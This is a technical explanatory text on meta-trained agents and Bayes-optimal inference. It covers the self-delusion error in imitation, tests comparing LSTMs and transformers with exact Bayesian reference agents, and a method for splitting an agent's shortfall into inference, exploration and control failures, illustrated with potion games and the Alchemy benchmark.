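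Thompson sampling is generally not Bayes-optimal. After one gain with red in the noisy potion game, a Thompson sampling agent would use red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent always uses red. Suppose the agent could also give up half a point to read a label that names the good potion. An expert who already knows the answer never reads the label, so an agent that imitates such experts never reads it either, even when enough trials remain for the information to be worth more than half a point.

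Training has to use reward to produce a Bayes-optimal agent. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the network estimates the future return of each available action. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next action. Because θ is not an input to the network, the estimate with the lowest average error is again an average over the possible structures, weighted by the belief. The agent begins by acting at random and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates.

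Training an agent to act is harder than training it to predict because the training data depend on the agent's own policy. In the two-pull bandit, for example, arm A always gives 0.55 points and arm B is untested. Early in training, the agent makes its second pull at random, so pulling B first earns 1.025 on average and pulling A first earns 1.075. Training therefore favours A. B becomes the better first pull only once the agent has learned to keep B after a success and drop it after a failure. If the agent stops trying B before then, it no longer generates the episodes it needs to learn this response. The slow shift from random to greedy choices is meant to give the agent enough time to learn how to respond to B's result and then to learn to pull B first.

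### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Like the learner that studied recordings of the potion game, an imitator can mistake its own choices for an expert's. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace this error to a single factor in the belief update. The correct update after watching an expert take action a, with result o, is

b(θ) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

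An agent that chose the action a itself has to drop the factor P(a | θ), which leaves the usual belief update. This treats the action as an intervention, often written do(a).

The error can be large enough to make an agent more confident in a hypothesis after seeing evidence against it. In an example from *Shaking the foundations*, the best of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, its belief that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08. But if it counts its own pull as an expert's choice, the pull multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 by six, while the failure divides them by only three, so its belief rises to 0.33.

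Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each update. With the wrong update, the agent found the best arm in one run and mostly repeated a bad one in the other two. With the correct update, it was choosing the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the effect, but the calculation explains why it happens.

Agents trained on reward from their own actions normally avoid this error. Reinforcement learning treats an action as selecting which distribution the next observation comes from, so the factor P(a | θ) never enters the inference. Language models are at greater risk because they learn from text by people who knew things that the text doesn't state. When a model then reads its own output as part of the context, it may treat its earlier guess as a statement by someone better informed. In a record of actions, this inference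 failure could easily look like a reluctance to explore. The effect is small when the observations clearly reveal the hidden structure.

*Shaking the foundations* also proposes counterfactual teaching as a remedy. The agent predicts the expert's action and takes its own, and then the expert reveals what it would have done in that situation. Training penalises the agent more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. This method needs an expert that can respond to situations the agent has created. Fixed recordings can't replace that expert because they show only what followed the expert's own actions. In 2021, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

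### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained networks reach the optimum on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes this as a first targeted comparison of its kind. In the prediction tasks, the agent forecast coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or normal distributions. The bandits gave either win-or-lose or normally distributed rewards. Every task lasted 20 steps, and each episode had a new hidden parameter.

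Mikulik and colleagues chose these tasks because exact beliefs about them reduce to a few numbers with simple update rules. The reference agent for the bandits picked the arm with the higher Gittins index, so it may perform slightly below the true optimum in episodes of only 20 steps.

The trained agents were LSTMs with one layer before the memory and one after. Each layer had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained the predictors on log-loss for 10 million steps and the bandit agents on discounted reward for 100 million. They trained ten agents per task from different random starting weights and evaluated them over 500 episodes.

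For prediction tasks, they measured the distance between an agent and the reference by the KL divergence between the two forecasts, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over episodes:

d = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t KL(reference's forecast ‖ agent's forecast)

Here k runs over the K episodes. For example, if the correct probability of heads is 2/3 and the agent assigns 0.6, that step adds about 0.014 bits.

This measure doesn't work for bandits, because they can have more than one optimal policy. When both arms have the same prior, it makes no difference which one the agent pulls first. If the reference always starts with the left arm and the agent always starts with the right, the KL divergence is infinite although both play perfectly. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared rewards:

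d = | (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t (reference's reward − agent's reward) |

This distance counts only deviations that change the reward. It is computed from the expected reward of each chosen arm instead of the sampled reward, to reduce the role of luck. A small drawback is that the absolute value hides whether an agent did slightly better or worse than the reference.

By these measures, the trained agents were nearly indistinguishable from the reference on all 14 tasks. The ten training runs differed early on but settled on the same behaviour, which supports the theoretical claim that meta-training converges on the Bayes-optimal policy. The agents did not improve evenly across an episode, because they learned different parts of the task at different stages of training. They also stayed close to the reference when Mikulik and colleagues extended the episodes to 30 steps.

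### Comparing the computations

Two agents can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues used a test from computer science that treats each agent as a state machine. A state machine's current state and input together determine its next state and output. The reference agent's state consists of its counts or similar statistics, while the LSTM's state is a vector of 64 or 512 numbers.

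Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be consistently translated into A's. When both machines receive the same inputs, B's translated states must follow a path that A would take, and the outputs must agree. Two machines that can simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

For neural networks, the test has to be approximate. It runs as follows.

1. Both agents receive the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained LSTM chooses the arms, and the reference receives the same record of choices and rewards.
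2. A statistical method called principal component analysis compresses the LSTM's state to the two to four dimensions that vary most, as many as the reference's state has.
3. A separate network learns to translate one agent's states into the other's. Its average squared error on new episodes is the state dissimilarity.
4. The experimenters put the translated state into the other agent and compare the resulting output with the original agent's output. This gives the output dissimilarity.

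Translating LSTM states into reference states gave almost negligible values for both dissimilarities, so the reference can simulate the trained agents. In the other direction, the outputs did not always agree, so the trained agents could not reliably simulate the reference.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to unnecessary information in the trained agents' memories. After heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, the reference is in the same state, with two heads and one tail, but an LSTM may be in two different states that lead to the same prediction. The training objective does not reward the network for merging them. Each LSTM state can be mapped to the reference's state, but the reference's state does not determine which LSTM state to map back to. The test may also contribute to the asymmetry. When the experimenters put a reference state into the LSTM, they set the remaining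 dimensions of its memory to their average values, which would alter the output if any of those dimensions affected it.

Surprisingly, untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones on state dissimilarity. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to give each history a different memory state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state even though the network has learned nothing about the task. Compressing the states doesn't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones either. The table gives the share of the variation in LSTM states that remains after compression.

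| Tasks | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses (3) | 98% | 92–96% |
| Three categories (3) | 93–94% | 95–96% |
| Exponential numbers (2) | 95–97% | 96–97% |
| Normal numbers (2) | 95–97% | 88–94% |
| Win-or-lose bandits (2) | 97–98% | 96–97% |
| Normal-reward bandits (2) | 94–95% | 90–92% |

For this reason, low state dissimilarity counts as evidence only when output dissimilarity is also low. The same caution applies when diagnosing a failing agent. If an experimenter can decode the correct belief from the agent's memory, the agent has kept the evidence, but it may not have drawn the conclusion itself, or may be unable to use it. In a published report, one of the paper's NeurIPS (2020) reviewers raised a related doubt about how much of the structural result came from the translating network.

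### Later tests with transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also come very close to exact Bayesian prediction. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), the hidden structure is a random one-to-one pairing between two sets of symbols. Each revealed pair rules out one partner for the remaining symbols. With eight symbols in each set and five known pairs, for example, three partners are equally likely, so the forecast should have an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. On 2,000 new pairings, the entropy of forecasts from a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. The KL divergence from the exact forecast, which also detects probability placed on the wrong symbols, stayed below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) at every position.

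The Bayes-optimal agent is guaranteed to be optimal only on average over the prior. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) distinguishes a predictor's regret relative to an oracle from its gap to the exact Bayesian predictor. No predictor has a lower expected loss than the Bayesian one when the test draws parameters from the full prior, but the gap can be negative when the test fixes some of them. For instance, always predicting 0.5 beats the Bayesian predictor on a fair coin. An agent tested on a few selected tasks may therefore outperform the reference even when the reference is computed correctly.

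The evidence on action is less complete. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) found that a good predictor can still lead to poor exploration in a two-armed bandit. A separate transformer predicted each arm's rewards, and Thompson sampling used the predictions to choose an arm. Thompson sampling needs a plausible value for each arm's average reward, but a prediction of only the next reward mixes uncertainty about this average with the noise in a single pull. A longer run of simulated rewards, each conditioned on the ones before, can separate the two. Over 100 pulls and 1,000 sampled bandits, simulating several steps ahead led to up to 60 percent less regret than using single-step predictions. The result doesn't show how much of the remaining regret was avoidable.

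The same limitation applies to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which tested Google's Gemma 2 language models, now an old and small family, on bandits with 5, 10 and 20 arms. The models did clearly better than random choice, and fine-tuning the smallest one with reinforcement learning reduced its regret further. In a harder version based on film ratings, where the best choice depended on the context, the models barely matched random choice before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model performed about as well as UCB, a standard rule that favours options the agent has rarely tried. Training can therefore repair much of the deficit, but UCB is a heuristic, so matching it doesn't prove that an agent is optimal.

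Experimenters can also check an agent's use of evidence without access to its memory. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) shows that if a transformer acts by Thompson sampling in bandits with win-or-lose or normally distributed rewards, its choice probabilities can depend only on the number of pulls and total reward for each arm. Changing the order of past pulls should therefore leave those probabilities unchanged. An agent that responds to the order is using its evidence incorrectly. Passing this test doesn't guarantee good performance, though, since an agent that always pulls the left arm would also pass.

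Extra training signals may bring an agent's memory closer to the exact belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applied a state-machine simulation analysis to agents that see only part of the state. Agents that also learned to predict future observations had internal representations closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs than agents with conventional meta-training. But a memory can differ from the minimal belief without visibly affecting behaviour, as it did in the LSTMs on the 14 tasks.

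### What a shortfall on a harder task means

Mikulik and colleagues state that their result requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that converges to it. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that an agent which meets both conditions is of course optimal, which is a fair description of the theory. The experiments show that modest LSTMs meet both conditions on these 14 tasks. However, learning a two-armed bandit took 100 million training steps, and the reviewer considered this inefficiency the most surprising result in the paper.

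Both conditions are easy to meet on these tasks. A few numbers summarise all the evidence, and the reviewer noted that the best choice in a two-armed bandit depends on those numbers in a simple, smooth way. In chess and Go, the best move depends on the position in such a complicated way that programs search ahead, and these LSTMs had no mechanism for doing that. A second reviewer saw no reason to expect anything but Bayes-optimal behaviour on such simple tasks, and asked for experiments that could have shown otherwise. That reviewer also suspected that the extra distinctions in the LSTMs' memories might reflect accidental patterns in the training data and, if so, could start to affect behaviour on unfamiliar tasks.

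In one experiment, Mikulik and colleagues deliberately violated the first condition by replacing the LSTM with networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows severely damaged performance. Extending the window to the whole episode restored it almost completely on some tasks, including the three-category ones, but on others performance levelled off before recovering fully. A window of that length contains all the evidence, so the remaining shortfall must have arisen because the network couldn't compute the optimal solution or because training didn't find it.

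Both conditions also assume that training uses the same prior and objective as the reference agent. When Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how training episodes are generated, the resulting agents were sensitive to risk and ambiguity instead of Bayes-optimal.

When a meta-trained agent does poorly on a harder task, as two strong agents did in Alchemy, the results on simple tasks show that the shortfall is not inherent in meta-training, because the same kind of training reached the optimum on those tasks. But they don't identify the cause. The network may lack the memory or computation that the optimal policy requires, in which case more training of the same network won't help. Or the network may be capable of the optimal policy but have settled on a worse one during training, like the two-pull agent that gave up on arm B before it had learned to use the result.

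An experimenter with a reference agent can try to separate these cases by training the same network to copy the reference agent's choices. If the network learns to copy them, it can represent the policy, and reward-based training failed to find it. A failure to copy is harder to interpret, because this kind of training can get stuck too. Neither outcome shows whether the original agent's inference, exploration or control was at fault. Too little memory may cause wrong inferences or the loss of a plan partway through, and stopping training too early can leave any of the three undeveloped.

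## How reference scores and supplied information locate a failure

An experimenter can do one of the agent's steps for it and see whether its score recovers. To learn why an agent succeeds, researchers often remove its components one at a time, which is called ablation. Wang and colleagues did the opposite with an agent that was failing in Alchemy, adding things that included information about the hidden structure. They call such help "merely diagnostic" because an agent that relies on it has not solved the task.

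### Five scores

The diagnosis compares five average scores on the same task distribution:

- O is the score of the oracle, which knows the hidden structure from the start.
- I is the score of the ideal observer, which has to infer the structure.
- A is the agent's score with no added input.
- A_b is the agent's score with belief-state input, which is the ideal observer's belief computed from the agent's own evidence.
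- A_g is the agent's score with ground-truth input, which describes the actual hidden structure.

The distance from the oracle to the agent then splits into three parts:

O − A = (O − I) + (I − A_b) + (A_b − A)

The equation holds for any scores at all, because I and A_b cancel out. Whether it is useful depends on what the parts mean.

The unavoidable loss, O − I, is the score an agent loses because it starts without knowing the structure. It is a property of the task, so no training can remove it.

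The belief gain, A_b − A, is the rise in score when the agent is given the correct belief. The agent could have worked out this belief from its own observations and the task distribution, so a gain points to an inference failure, in which the agent either didn't work out the belief or didn't get it into a form it could use. A mismatched prior can also produce a gain, because the supplied belief is based on the reference agent's prior.

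The remaining loss, I − A_b, is what the agent still loses when the ideal observer does its inference. It may come from poor exploration, where the agent collects too little evidence for even a correct belief to be precise, or from poor control, where the agent acts badly on a belief that is precise enough, and the size of the loss doesn't show which.

Ground-truth input can separate them. An agent that knows the structure has nothing left to find out, so if it still scores below the oracle, its control is at fault. The oracle is the right comparison because ground-truth input raises the highest attainable average to O, whereas belief-state input leaves it at I. If O is much higher than I, an agent that knows the truth but only matches the ideal observer is wasting most of its advantage. In Alchemy, the two reference scores are so close that it hardly matters which one is used for comparison.

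### A game with two trials

Suppose one of two potions earns 10 points and the other loses 12, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Passing earns nothing. An episode has two trials, and the same potion is good in both.

The oracle uses the good potion twice and scores 20. The ideal observer tries a potion in the first trial, which loses 1 point on average, and then uses the good potion in the second trial for 10 points. Its average score is 9, compared with 0 for always passing. The unavoidable loss relative to the oracle is therefore 11 points on average. In half of the episodes, the ideal observer tries the wrong potion first and finishes 22 points behind the oracle.

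Three faulty agents serve as examples. A forgetful agent takes a potion in every trial but ignores the results, so it chooses at random unless its input includes which potion is more likely to be good. A cautious agent draws correct conclusions but takes a potion only if it expects to gain points in the current trial. A random agent takes a random potion whatever it knows.

| Agent | No input (A) | Belief (A_b) | Truth (A_g) | Belief gain (A_b − A) | Remaining loss (I − A_b) | Loss despite the truth (O − A_g) |
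|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | −2 | 9 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Random | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 11 | 22 |

The forgetful agent and the random agent behave identically without added input, but only the forgetful agent improves when given the belief. It still tries a random potion in the first trial, when the belief is at even odds, but in the second it uses the belief to choose the good potion. It reaches the ideal observer's score, so inference was its only problem.

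The cautious agent gains nothing from being given the belief either. It never takes a potion, so the belief stays at even odds and adds nothing to what the agent already knew. On this test alone, the cautious and random agents would look much alike, because neither gains from the belief and both still have a large loss. Giving them the truth raises the cautious agent's score to 20 but leaves the random agent's at −2, which shows that the cautious agent was failing to explore and the random agent was failing to control its actions.

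Ranking these agents by raw score would be misleading. The cautious agent scores higher than the forgetful one, but the forgetful one needs only a correct belief to play optimally.

### Failures that hide other failures

An inert agent neither experiments nor learns from results, but it does use reliable information when it gets any. It passes in both trials and scores 0. With belief-state input it still scores 0, since it produces no evidence for the belief to reflect, and with the truth it scores 20. The cautious agent gets the same scores. The inert agent's inference failure can't be detected from these scores because the agent never produces any evidence to learn from.

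A control failure can hide even more. The random agent scores −2 in all three conditions whether it tracks the belief perfectly or has no idea which potion is good.

Giving an agent more information than the belief but less than the full truth can sometimes reveal a hidden failure. In *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Zhang and Liu make planning problems easier by telling the agent which region the current state lies in, but not necessarily the state itself. In the potion game, such partial information could be a label that names the good potion and is right in four episodes out of five. Following it in the first trial earns 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 12 = 5.6 points on average, so even the cautious agent takes the potion. It then sees the result and earns 10 in the second trial, for a total of 15.6, the best possible score with this label. The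 inert agent also follows the label, but it learns nothing from the result and follows the label again. It scores only 11.2, and this shortfall reveals its inference failure.

The same label shows that giving an agent the truth does not fully test its control. If a Thompson sampling agent had to make a single choice at odds of 0.8 to 0.2, it would earn 2.96 points on average instead of 5.6, because it sometimes takes the less likely potion. Given the truth, it would choose perfectly. Its fault is that it acts badly on probabilities, but an experimenter who saw a loss when the agent was given the belief and none when it was given the truth would diagnose an exploration failure, even though exploration is useless when there is only one choice.

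The reference agent can also share the tested agent's failure. Wang and colleagues' ideal observer plans only to the end of the current trial, to save computation. They report that this loses little in Alchemy, where one trial is usually enough to narrow down the possibilities. In the potion game a trial is a single move, so a reference with the same limit would always pass and score 0. The cautious agent would then have no remaining loss, and the forgetful agent with belief-state input would beat the reference by 9 points. A clearly negative remaining loss like this should make researchers suspect the reference.

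### Why the parts are not shares of blame

The number of points the decomposition attributes to inference and to everything else depends on the order of the repairs. If an experimenter repairs the inert agent's inference first, its score doesn't change, because the agent has no evidence. Repairing exploration then brings the score to 9. If the experimenter repairs exploration first, the agent tries a potion in the first trial, ignores the result and passes in the second, so its score falls to −1. Repairing inference then adds 10 points.

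| Order of repairs | Change from inference | Change from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Inference first | 0 | +9 |
| Exploration first | +10 | −1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives 5 points to inference and 4 to exploration, but this is only a convention for dividing a joint effect, since the agent needs both repairs to score above zero. In the standard decomposition, the agent given the belief always explores either as it did before or in response to that belief, so the method tends to understate inference failures in agents that explore little.

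Subtracting control losses doesn't work either. Suppose an agent explores and infers perfectly but picks up the wrong bottle one time in ten. Once it knows the good potion, it averages 7.8 points per trial instead of 10. With ground-truth input, it knows the good potion in both trials, so it loses 4.4 points compared with the oracle. With belief-state input, its first choice is a guess, so a slip in that trial doesn't change its average score, and the remaining loss is only 2.2 points. An experimenter who attributed the 4.4 points to poor control and subtracted them from the remaining loss would calculate a loss of −2.2 points from poor exploration.

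### What an error in the belief can cost

The belief gain shows how much an agent loses by using its own belief in place of the correct one. There is also a theoretical limit on this loss. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that plans with some summary of its history, such as a slightly wrong belief. The summary has to support two predictions for every possible history and every action at step t. The expected reward it predicts must be within ε_t of the true one, and its forecast of what the summary will be at the next step must be within δ_t of the true distribution. If the agent plans optimally as though its summary were exact, its expected return over T steps falls short of the optimum by at most 2α, where

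α = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ε_t + Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} ρ_{t+1} δ_t

The factor ρ_{t+1} converts an error in probabilities into an error in points. If δ_t is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ_{t+1} is half the range of the values the agent assigns to situations at step t + 1. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate the action it takes by up to α and underrate the best action by the same amount. For tasks that go on indefinitely, with bounded rewards, a discount factor γ and constant errors ε and δ, the limit becomes 2(ε + γρδ)/(1 − γ).

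In the potion game, suppose an agent treats results as less reliable than they are. After a success with red, it should be certain that red is good, but its belief rises only to 0.95. It expects another dip in red to earn 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 12 = 8.9 points instead of 10, so ε_2 is 1.1. The other errors are zero because the agent is right about the first trial and correctly predicts its own next belief. The theorem therefore limits the loss to 2.2 points. The actual loss is zero because the agent still tries a potion and then uses the right one.

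If the belief rises only to 0.60, the agent still plays optimally. If it rises only to 0.59, the agent expects to earn 0.98 points in the second trial, which doesn't make up for the 1 point it expects to lose in the first. It therefore passes in both trials and misses all 9 points that the ideal observer earns. The theorem's limit on the loss is about 18 points here. Lowering the belief from 0.60 to 0.59 takes the agent from optimal play to never experimenting, so we can't tell much about how many points an error in the belief loses from its size unless we also know which decisions it affects. The theorem rules out large losses only when the errors are small.

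Subramanian and colleagues also derive a limit directly from the distance between the agent's belief and the correct one. The limit grows in proportion to that distance and, for long horizons, with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Its exact constants are less secure than the general theorem, because the proof assumes that updating on an observation never enlarges an error in the belief, and a single observation can enlarge it. For example, if the correct probability of a structure is 0.01 and the agent believes it is 0.02, an observation 99 times more likely under that structure than otherwise raises the correct probability to 0.50 and the agent's to 0.67. Averaged over the possible observations, however, an update can at most double the distance, so a limit of the same form still holds with larger constants.

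A more practical difficulty is that the errors have to be small for every history, including those in which the agent is already confused. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, argue that language-model agents violate this condition when they ask questions over several turns to solve a problem. They compare the model's belief update with the exact Bayesian one, and measure the distance of a belief b from the true structure s* as −log b(s*), which is zero when the agent is certain of the truth. Their central assumption is that beyond some distance, the model's update errors grow at least in proportion to the distance. From this and some conditions on the observations and the agent's policy, they prove that an agent whose belief has strayed far enough makes no further progress on average, which they call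 a belief trap. In tests with two older open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest update errors rose with distance on the task they examined.

In a belief trap, the agent asks redundant or uninformative questions, so its inference failure looks like an exploration failure. If the agent were given the correct belief at every turn, its questions might improve too, and the belief gain would include the benefit of evidence that the agent could not have collected on its own.

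### Adding an input to a trained agent, or retraining with it

For neural networks, the scores A, A_b and A_g usually come from separately trained agents. A network that has never received a belief as input can't be expected to respond sensibly to one, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate agent with each kind of added input and tested it with that same kind. Their comparison shows how well this type of network can learn to play when given the belief, but it doesn't directly show what the original agent would have done with it.

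The agent whose belief rises only to 0.59 scores differently with the correct belief depending on whether it is retrained. If the experimenter leaves the agent unchanged and shows it the correct belief before each trial, it learns nothing new in the first trial, because the correct belief is even odds, which it already held. It still expects to learn very little from a dip, so it passes and scores 0. With the truth it scores 20. These scores match the cautious agent's, although this agent's fault is in how it expects to learn from results. If the experimenter retrains the agent with the correct belief as input, it can discover that one dip makes the belief certain. It then scores 9, and the belief gain correctly identifies inference as the fault.

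Retraining introduces its own confound because it also changes how hard the task is to learn. As in the two-pull bandit, an agent without added input may stop experimenting before it has learned to use the results. If, after a dip, it takes the good potion with probability q and the bad one otherwise, it averages 22q − 13 for the episode. This is positive only when q exceeds 0.59, so until then the agent earns more by passing.

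With belief-state input, the agent only has to learn to take the potion that the belief favours, rather than remember its action and interpret the result, so q can rise much sooner. Ground-truth input makes the task easier still, because the agent can earn 10 points in the first trial by taking the named potion, without experimenting. Zhang and Liu's altered planning problems are easier to solve than the originals for a similar reason, although they reduce computation rather than training.

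Zou and colleagues describe another way that poor inference can harm training. When the reward comes only at the end, the training algorithm has to estimate how much each earlier action contributed. They argue that when an agent falls into a belief trap and asks a long series of useless questions, this can lower the estimates for the good questions that came before, and so teach the agent to explore less. In failed runs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, they found that the estimates for early steps did drift downwards. The drift was weaker when they ended training episodes once progress had stalled, which also raised final performance by up to 30 points across five tasks. An agent that trains with the correct belief would largely avoid these long series of useless questions, and could learn to explore better for that reason alone.

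A belief gain from retraining is therefore good evidence that the network can learn to act on a correct belief, and that its difficulty was in getting from the raw evidence to that belief. It does not show whether the original network was unable to make the inference or failed to learn it. Longer training without the belief input can help decide this, since a score that keeps rising suggests slow learning. Training another agent with beliefs from unrelated episodes is a useful control. This input has the same size and format but contains no information about the current structure, so any gain it brings must have another cause.

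A different side effect of retraining with the truth is that the agent has no reason to learn to experiment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent given the ground truth as input narrowed down the possible chemistries less effectively than the one given the belief state. This is sensible behaviour for an agent that already knows the answer, so researchers shouldn't count it as an exploration failure.

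The format of the belief can also lower the score. Wang and colleagues' code for a chemistry has 28 numbers, which is enough to specify any one of the 167,424 possible chemistries. A complete belief needs a probability for each chemistry, and compressing it into 28 separate probabilities would lose the connections between features. Suppose that in another game every potion is either acidic or alkaline, and mixing red with yellow earns 10 points if they are the same kind and loses 12 if they are not. The evidence shows that they are the same kind but not which kind. The correct belief gives probability one half to "both acidic" and one half to "both alkaline", so the agent should mix them. An encoding that lists only the probability that each potion is acidic would give 0.5 for both, and it would give the same values if the potions were certain to differ.

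An agent that relied on this encoding could not tell the two situations apart. If both were equally common, mixing would lose 1 point on average, so the agent would do best to pass and miss the 10 points. The loss would appear in I − A_b as if the agent had explored or acted badly. To detect this, researchers can give only the encoded belief to a planner that makes no mistakes. If the planner also scores below the ideal observer, the encoding has discarded information that affects the score.

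## How agents score against the ideal observer in Alchemy

Alchemy is complicated enough that strong learning agents fail at it, yet small enough for a program to keep an exact belief about its hidden structure. Wang and colleagues wanted both properties because earlier tasks for meta-trained agents usually had only one. Bandits allow exact comparisons but are very simple, while collections of Atari games are much richer but come from a distribution nobody can write down.

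### Stones, potions and chemistries

At the start of each trial, the agent sees three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows its current value (−3, −1, 1 or 15 points). Potions come in six colours. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The agent earns a stone's value only by dropping it into the cauldron before the trial ends. An episode has ten trials with new stones and potions each time, but the chemistry stays the same.

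Only eight kinds of stone occur in an episode, and they correspond to the corners of a cube. Each corner has three coordinates, c = (c₁, c₂, c₃), and each coordinate is −1 or 1. A stone's value is the sum of its coordinates, except that the corner with three 1s is worth 15. One corner is therefore worth −3, three are worth −1, three are worth 1, and one is worth 15. A potion moves a stone along an edge of the cube:

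c′ = c + 2p if that edge exists, and c′ = c otherwise

Here p is a step of length 1 along one axis, in either direction. All potions of one colour have the same p during an episode. The colours form three pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. These pairs never change, so an agent can learn them during meta-training. In each new episode, it has to find out which axis each pair acts on and in which direction each colour acts.

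Some edges may be missing. Suppose the best stone is large, blue and pointy, and turquoise makes stones larger, but only if they are purple. A small, blue, pointy stone differs from the best stone only in size, but turquoise has no effect on it. The agent first has to turn the stone purple with red, which looks like a mistake because it lowers the stone's value from 1 to −1. It can then enlarge the stone with turquoise and turn it blue again with green. The missing edge makes the agent use three potions instead of one.

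Wang and colleagues call a rule like "only purple stones can change size" a precondition. For each episode, the game picks a number of preconditions from zero to three with equal probability, then picks a cube with that many. The game uses only the 109 connected cubes, in which a stone can reach every corner from every other. Only the complete cube has no preconditions, so it appears in a quarter of all episodes.

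The total number of chemistries is

48 × 32 × 109 = 167,424

There are 48 possible sets of potion effects, since there are 3! ways to assign the three pairs to the three axes and 2³ ways to choose their directions. There are 32 ways to match corners to appearances. In eight of these, the axes of the cube line up with size, colour and shape. In the other 24, the game rotates the cube by 45 degrees, so some potions change two features at once.

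The game has two versions. In the 3D version, the agent sees a small video image and has to move around, grasp stones and carry them to the potions, with 60 seconds per trial. The symbolic version has the same chemistries but gives the agent a list of features instead of an image. At each of the 20 steps in a trial, the agent chooses a stone and a potion, chooses a stone and the cauldron, or does nothing.

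### Three reference agents

The oracle knows the chemistry and searches all sequences of actions for the one that scores highest in the current trial. This is also the best policy for the whole episode, because an agent that already knows the chemistry can't do anything in one trial that helps it in the next.

The random heuristic uses no information about the chemistry. It dips stones in random potions until one reaches 15 points, puts that stone in the cauldron and continues with the others. When the potions run out, it also cashes in any stones with a positive value. This is a fairly demanding baseline. If all eight corners are equally likely at the start, an agent that used no potions and only cashed in positive stones would earn 67.5 points per episode. Random dipping with the 15-point stopping rule earns more than twice as much.

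The ideal observer combines an exact belief over all the chemistries with the kind of search described earlier. For each stone, it considers applying each potion on the table, averaging over the possible results, or putting the stone in the cauldron, which earns the stone's points and leaves the belief unchanged. Every action in this search uses up a potion or a stone, so the search is at most 15 actions deep. The belief carries over into the next trial, but the search covers only the current one. Wang and colleagues explain that searching the whole episode would be computationally intractable and bring little benefit.

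The ideal observer is not quite Bayes-optimal for the episode, because its search stops at the end of each trial. Suppose it has a stone worth −1 near the end of the first trial and no potions that could make it valuable. Dipping the stone in an unfamiliar potion would not lower the score, and the result could be useful in the next nine trials. A Bayes-optimal agent might therefore run this test, but the ideal observer assigns it no value. The ideal observer's score is still a good substitute for the true optimum, because the optimum must lie between that score and the oracle's, and those two scores are very close.

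### The scores

Wang and colleagues trained two agents and named them after their training algorithms. IMPALA has an LSTM as its memory, and V-MPO has a transformer. In the 3D version, neither agent scored above zero without help, so each first trained on a single fixed chemistry with extra rewards for using potions. V-MPO learned the symbolic version from scratch. The table gives average scores over 1,000 test episodes, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. In the last column, 0 percent is the random heuristic's score and 100 percent is the ideal observer's.

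| Agent | Points per episode | Distance covered from heuristic to ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| V-MPO, 3D | 156.2 | 8% |
| V-MPO, symbolic | 155.4 | 7% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA, 3D | 140.2 | −4% |

The symbolic V-MPO agent scored 9.7 points more than the heuristic, while the ideal observer scored 138.7 points more. Despite extremely long training, V-MPO closed only about 7 percent of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer.

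The unavoidable loss, which is the difference between the oracle and the ideal observer, is only about 4 points, or 1.4 percent of the oracle's score, with an uncertainty of about 2 points at most. In the two-trial potion game of the previous section, an agent lost 11 of the oracle's 20 points by not knowing the structure. The loss in Alchemy is small because potions are plentiful, their effects are immediately visible and never random, and what an agent learns stays useful for ten trials. The fixed pairs also help, because once an agent has seen one colour from each of the three pairs change a stone, it knows what all six colours do, although some edges may still be missing.

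Alchemy therefore tests inference far more than it tests exploration that requires giving up points. An agent has to use potions to learn anything, but it would use them anyway to improve its stones. It rarely has to give up points for information, and an agent that is poor at judging when doing so is worthwhile would lose little. So a high score in Alchemy would be weak evidence that an agent can explore well when experiments lower its score.

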